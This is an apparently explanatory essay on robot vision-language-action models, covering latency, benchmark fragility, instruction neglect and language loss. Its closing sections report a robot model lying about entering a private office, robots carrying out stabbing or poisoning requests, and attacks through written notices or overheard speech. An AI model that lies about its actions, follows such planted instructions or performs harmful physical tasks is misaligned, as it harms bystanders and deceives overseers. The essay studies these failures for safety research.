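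Moshi has to produce a slice of sound, even if it is only silence, every 80 milliseconds, which leaves no time for long reasoning. A live assistant could fill the wait with a phrase such as "let me check" while a slower model works out the answer. This is similar to a robot carrying out one chunk of actions while computing the next, but pausing is less risky in speech because there is no object to drop.

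### A passing limit or a lasting design?

Faster hardware can shorten the delay. Agouzoul cites estimates that π0 takes 3 milliseconds per chunk on a B100, a powerful data-centre chip; 53 on a Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to fit in a robot; and 273 through a slow cloud connection. If the B100 figure is right, π0 could compute a new plan for every command and would hardly need chunks to cover a delay. These estimates are optimistic, though. They put π0 at 31 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, whereas Black and colleagues cite a measurement of 46 milliseconds for the backbone alone. But even if the B100 took five times as long as estimated, it would finish within 20 milliseconds.

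*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on controlling robots with language models, lists slow thinking and slow internet connections among the present limits but expects developers to overcome them. The rapid rise of GPT-6.2 Astra supports this optimism, since a general-purpose model that keeps getting better and faster could make separate robot models unnecessary.

Black and colleagues, however, expect the best VLA models to grow along with their training data, which would use up much of the gain from faster chips. They also point out that speedup methods can't reduce a model's work below one pass through the network. Reasoning in words takes one pass per token. A plan of 500 tokens at 5 milliseconds each takes 2.5 seconds. A chip ten times faster would cut that to 0.25 seconds, which is still enough time for 12 commands. Developers may also use the extra speed for longer reasoning, which often gives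 better plans.

The second view is more convincing about speed. A robot can take its time deciding which cupboard to open, but it has to tighten its grip immediately, so a capable robot will probably always need some computation that runs faster than its reasoning. The fast and slow parts can be trained together, as in NEO-VLA, which runs its backbone once per chunk and its action expert ten times. The difference in speed seems much more likely to last than the division between a reasoning model such as ER and a VLA model, especially if the reasoning model can write its own fast routines.

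## How do these agents fail, and is the shared design to blame?

The best robot models succeed in 97% to 99% of trials on LIBERO's simulated household tasks, but the same models fail almost completely if someone moves the objects first. Some models act on the camera image and ignore the instruction, or lose language ability during robot training. Text or speech that didn't come from the user can also influence what they do. Using one model for text, images, sound and action causes some of these failures directly but has little to do with others.

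### When the scene changes

The LIBERO benchmark tests a model in scenes that closely match its training recordings, with the same objects in nearly the same places. A model can therefore score well by learning one movement per scene. More trials don't reveal this, because they all use nearly the same layouts as the training recordings.

LIBERO-Pro changes one thing at a time. Fan and colleagues compare NEO-VLA with four other models on it:

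| Model | Different-looking objects | Moved objects | Reworded instruction | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93.0% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 90.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 20.8% | 95.8% | 0.8% |
| X-VLA | 79.0% | 0.8% | 96.8% | 6.8% |
| NEO-VLA | 84.3% | 3.0% | 98.0% | 6.3% |

The averages, between 45% and 53%, are misleading because each model does well on two of the changes and fails on the other two. OpenVLA seems to have learned to reach for a place rather than an object, which works for any mug that stands where the training mugs stood.

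The high scores for reworded instructions are also weak evidence that a model follows instructions, because a model that ignored them would pass the same test. That model would fail when the task itself changed.

LIBERO-Plus covers seven kinds of change, and its results look much better:

| What changes | π0 | π0.5 | Qwen-RobotManip | NEO-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 13.8% | 78.4% | 87.2% | 94.5% |
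| Robot | 6.0% | 73.6% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Instruction | 58.8% | 80.8% | 85.6% | 91.7% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 96.2% |
| Background | 81.4% | 94.1% | 97.7% | 96.6% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 89.0% | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Layout | 68.9% | 84.5% | 87.3% | 82.4% |
| All tasks | 53.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% | 89.7% |

NEO-VLA scored 82.4% when LIBERO-Plus changed the layout, but 3.0% when LIBERO-Pro moved the objects. The two tests presumably differ in how far they move the objects needed for the task, so a claim that a model is robust to new layouts means little without the details of the test.

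Fan and colleagues took their tidy and randomised scenes from RoboTwin 2.0. Between the tidy and the randomised scenes, Fast-WAM's score fell from 77.8% to 1.9% and StarVLA-OFT's from 46.5% to 3.2%. π0.5 fell less, from 70.7% to 46.0%, and NEO-VLA only from 75.8% to 69.4%. Fan and colleagues warn that small differences between models aren't meaningful, because simulator versions, cameras and training data differed between the projects, but these differences are large.

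All these models use transformers that combine images with instructions, but their scores in randomised scenes range from 2% to 69%. The shared design therefore can't be the main cause of the fragility. Training has a large effect. One version of Qwen-RobotManip, labelled "scratch" and so presumably without robot pretraining, scored 44.9% when the robot changed, compared with 75.5% for the full model. Most of CogACT2's advantage in randomised scenes also came from robot pretraining.

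Moved objects are a harder case, because none of the five models in LIBERO-Pro handled them well. An older kind of system would use one program to locate the mug and another to calculate a path to it. If the mug moves, the same method applies to the new coordinates. A network that goes straight from images to movements has to learn to adjust to the mug's position from varied examples, and may not learn this from recordings in which that position hardly changes. The comparisons don't include an older system, though, so they don't show how much better it would do or how often it would fail to find the mug.

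### Acting on the picture and ignoring the words

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model without instructions to find out how much such models need them. Their model combines Qwen3-VL, which has 4 billion weights, with a flow-matching action network. The table compares it with the same model trained with instructions. RoboCasa is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and the other four rows are the parts of LIBERO.

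| Test | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.7% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

A model can score fairly well on LIBERO without understanding language, because in three of its four parts each scene has only one task, so the model can identify the task from the image. In the fourth part, LIBERO Goal, the same scene appears with several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. The model without instructions averages 71.4% over all four parts. OpenVLA, which does get instructions, averages 76.5% in Fan and colleagues' table.

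The cause is the way laboratories record demonstrations. An operator typically repeats one task many times in a fixed scene, so a cabinet in the picture almost always means "open the cabinet". Lian and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule. Let a be the action, v the image and ℓ the instruction:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) · p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

The left side is the probability of an action given both the image and the instruction. On the right, p(a | v) is the action's probability given the image alone, and the fraction adjusts that probability for the instruction. If every cabinet scene comes with "open the cabinet", the numerator and denominator are both 1, so the instruction has no effect and the best prediction depends only on the image.

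Now suppose that half the recordings of a kitchen show a bowl going into the drawer and half show it going onto the stove. The image alone gives the drawer movement a probability of 0.5. The instruction "put the bowl in the drawer" also has a probability of 0.5 given the image, but nearly 1 given the drawer movement as well. The correction is therefore about 1/0.5 = 2, which raises the probability of the drawer movement from 0.5 to about 1. Here, a network can't predict the movement well without using the instruction.

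These experiments show that a model can take the shortcut, but not that every ordinary model does. The model trained with instructions scored 97.4% on LIBERO Goal, so it used the instructions when its training data made them necessary. A third experiment used real-robot recordings from more varied scenes. The training error was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. Lian and colleagues call the two comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. The model without instructions then failed almost completely in SimplerEnv, a simulator with unfamiliar-looking scenes, but we would expect a model that has to guess its task to do poorly there anyway.

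### Making the instruction count

LangForce changes the training so that movements have to carry information about the instruction:

1. The developers add 64 learned tokens, called action queries, to the sequence. The action network receives only the vectors that the language model computes for these queries.
2. In one version of each example, the order is image, queries, instruction. The queries come before the instruction, so they contain nothing about it.
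3. In the other version, the order is image, instruction, queries, so the queries can use both.
4. The action network learns to predict the movement from both versions, with a weight of 0.3 on the first and 0.7 on the second. The developers stop the first version's movement error from changing the language model, which might otherwise learn the shortcut.
5. An extra term, with a weight of 0.1, favours queries from the first version that make the instruction easier to predict. It is log p(ℓ | v, queries) − log p(ℓ | v).

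If the image alone gives the instruction a probability of 0.5 and the queries raise it to 0.8, the extra term is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. The language model could also increase this term by getting worse at predicting the instruction from the image, so the developers prevent training from changing the image-only probability. The robot uses only the order in step 3, so the method adds no computation at run time.

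In SimplerEnv, the success rate rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the queries without the new training raised it only to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the training. On RoboCasa, the rate rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. On a real arm that had to pick up one of four vegetables, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120.

Unfamiliar instructions remained difficult. When the block was a colour not in the training data, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 7 for π0.5 and 2 for the original model. When there were two blocks to put away, LangForce succeeded in 3 of 30.

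The extra term is also limited by how well the image alone predicts the instruction. If the image already gives the instruction a probability of 0.99, the queries can add at most 0.01. The method can therefore add least when the image nearly determines the instruction, which is also when it is most needed. For this reason, Lian and colleagues recommend recording more scenes in which several tasks are possible, and present LangForce as a way to get more from existing recordings.

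Related methods also separate the influence of the image from that of the instruction. BayesVLA (Lian et al.) first trains a network to predict movements from images alone, freezes it, and then trains a second part to account for the instruction. CogACT2 makes a similar distinction, but only at run time.

Sharing one network doesn't cause a model to neglect one of its inputs. Separate image and text networks, joined just before the output, would gain just as little from using the words if the picture alone showed which action to take. The neglected input also varies between models. The Perceiver underused sound and VT-WAM underused touch, while models with vision laziness neglect the picture and rely on words.

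A shared network makes it harder to rule out that an agent will ignore its instruction, because attention lets the action network use whatever input lowers the training error. If a separate program chose the target from the instruction and passed only its coordinates to the arm's controller, the controller couldn't ignore that choice. Dividing the work between a planner and a VLA model, as Google DeepMind does, doesn't give the same guarantee, because the VLA model still receives the camera image along with the planner's instruction and could follow the image instead.

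### How robot training erases language

A vision-language model learns to write from text. Robot training then adjusts the same weights to reduce errors in movement, without penalising worse text. In examples from Lian and colleagues, their original model could no longer hold a conversation after robot training, and its answer to a mathematics problem turned into repetitive gibberish. The LangForce version solved the same mathematics problem. Lian and colleagues think this version keeps its language ability because their training keeps language useful for predicting movements, but a few chosen examples can't show how much of that ability remains.

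ChatVLA, a 2025 project, gives two reasons for such losses: robot training overwrites the links between images and words, and control competes with understanding for the same weights.

A robot that never has to chat can still suffer from the loss, as NEO-VLA did in randomised scenes after training on actions alone.

Keeping some images and text in the training data helped, and apparently a small share can be enough. During NEO-VLA's main robot training, the developers added image-and-text examples only at every second step and gave their loss a weight of 0.1. They had also frozen the backbone for the first 113,400 steps, while the new action expert learned from scratch. When they then trained everything together, they set the backbone's learning rate to a quarter of the expert's. But CogACT2's exercise in writing coordinates showed that the choice of examples matters too.

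Another remedy, used in π*0.6, is to stop the action expert's training signal from reaching the backbone. This protects the backbone from an untrained expert's early errors, but the backbone still changes as it learns to predict movements as tokens.

Permanently freezing the backbone fully preserves what it has learned, because its weights never change. But it also weakens control, as Fan and colleagues' comparison of backbones showed. TwinBrainVLA, another project that Lian and colleagues describe, keeps a frozen model for general understanding and trains a second one for movement. This avoids the tradeoff but requires running two networks.

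Shared weights directly cause this failure, since training a separate controller couldn't damage a language model. But the damage also depends on the order of training, as it does in late fusion. Developers can avoid most of the loss by separating the weights or by continuing to train on both kinds of data. NEO-VLA's results favour the second option if the robot has to work in unfamiliar surroundings.

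### Instructions that arrive through the senses

A model also learns through language to refuse dangerous requests, and a robot receives language through more than its user's messages. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) lists text, images, video and sound as inputs, in any order. A model of this kind turns them all into vectors in the same network, and the user's request is only one part of the input. A tag can mark a token as sound, but it doesn't show whether a voice belongs to the robot's owner or to a television.

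A notice in front of the robot's camera, or a sentence spoken in the next room, could act as an instruction. The model has to learn from training which words to obey and which to treat as information about the scene. Each input that can carry language gives an outsider another way to try to influence the robot.

Developers have begun to measure how well robot models resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open benchmark that tests whether robot systems refuse unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), the company also reported 99.5% jailbreak resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. It didn't say whether the 99.5% was a score on the new benchmark.

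If the two figures are comparable, the share of successful attacks fell by a factor of 36, from 18% to 0.5%. Someone who can keep trying is still a threat, because if each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. The result also concerns Argon, a general-purpose reasoning model. Argon can control robots, and *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how it taught a four-legged robot to open a pedal bin, but the figure doesn't show how a VLA model would respond to the same requests. A model that resists disguised requests may also still follow instructions in a notice on a wall, where the user has asked for nothing wrong.

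Guardrails, which are separate checks around a model, are another defence. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) provides a simulator test that lets developers compare guardrails against the same known attacks. A guardrail that relies on the same misleading camera image as the model could make the same mistake, so it would be more useful with an independent source of information.

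In this case the problem is the shared sequence more than the shared weights. A Mixture-of-Transformers model has separate weights for text and images, but attention still lets the words in a picture affect what the model does. An older vision system that reports only the names and positions of objects can't pass on a written command, but it also can't read the warning on a bottle of cleaning fluid, which a household robot may need to do.

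### Does safety training carry over to movement?

A shared model can also make a robot safer. A conventional controller can limit speed and force, but it has no information about what a cup contains or who is reaching for it. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, uses tests based partly on reports of real injuries to measure whether general-purpose models can identify hazards, such as a box that may be too heavy to lift or hot coffee being handed to a child. Models can learn much of this from text, and a robot that uses the same model can apply it without a demonstration of every accident.

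Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* argues that reasoning in words helps Gemini Robotics 1.5 act safely around people and makes its decisions easier to inspect. A successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can detect when a person comes too close and stop the robot, according to Parada. The ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

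Training for robotics doesn't have to erase safety training. ER 2 follows Google's rules on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model it is based on, and the model card reports large gains in following safety instructions. But ER 2 produces text, so these results aren't evidence about models trained to produce movements.

Tests in which models control robots are less encouraging. In September 2026, the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which three models controlled real two-armed robots and received five hazardous requests. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused that request every time. There were two refusals in the other 280 trials.

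The three models were the robot model MolmoAct2 and two general-purpose models with extensive safety training, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Downing (2026) points out in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* that the requests, which included stabbing a baby doll, weren't disguised. A model might reasonably treat some of these requests as harmless, since a doll isn't a child, but this is harder to justify for the request to put a screwdriver in a toaster.

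In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues gave five recent Claude models six everyday situations, first as written questions and then as tasks for a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe and honest in writing but did much worse as robots, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

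Some failures involved more than misperception. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to expose failures, so the results don't estimate how often a robot would misbehave in a home. But they show that a model can answer questions about a situation well and still behave badly in it.

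A shared model therefore gives a robot access to what the model has learned about safety, but this helps only if the model recognises the danger and connects it with the movement the robot is about to make. Limits outside the model, such as a motor's fixed maximum force, still hold if the model has misread the scene, forgotten its training or followed a stranger's instruction. Google DeepMind assumes that no single layer of protection is reliable, so its safety plan combines the model's judgement with physical and operational safeguards. The model card for ER 2 also tells developers not to use it for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport.
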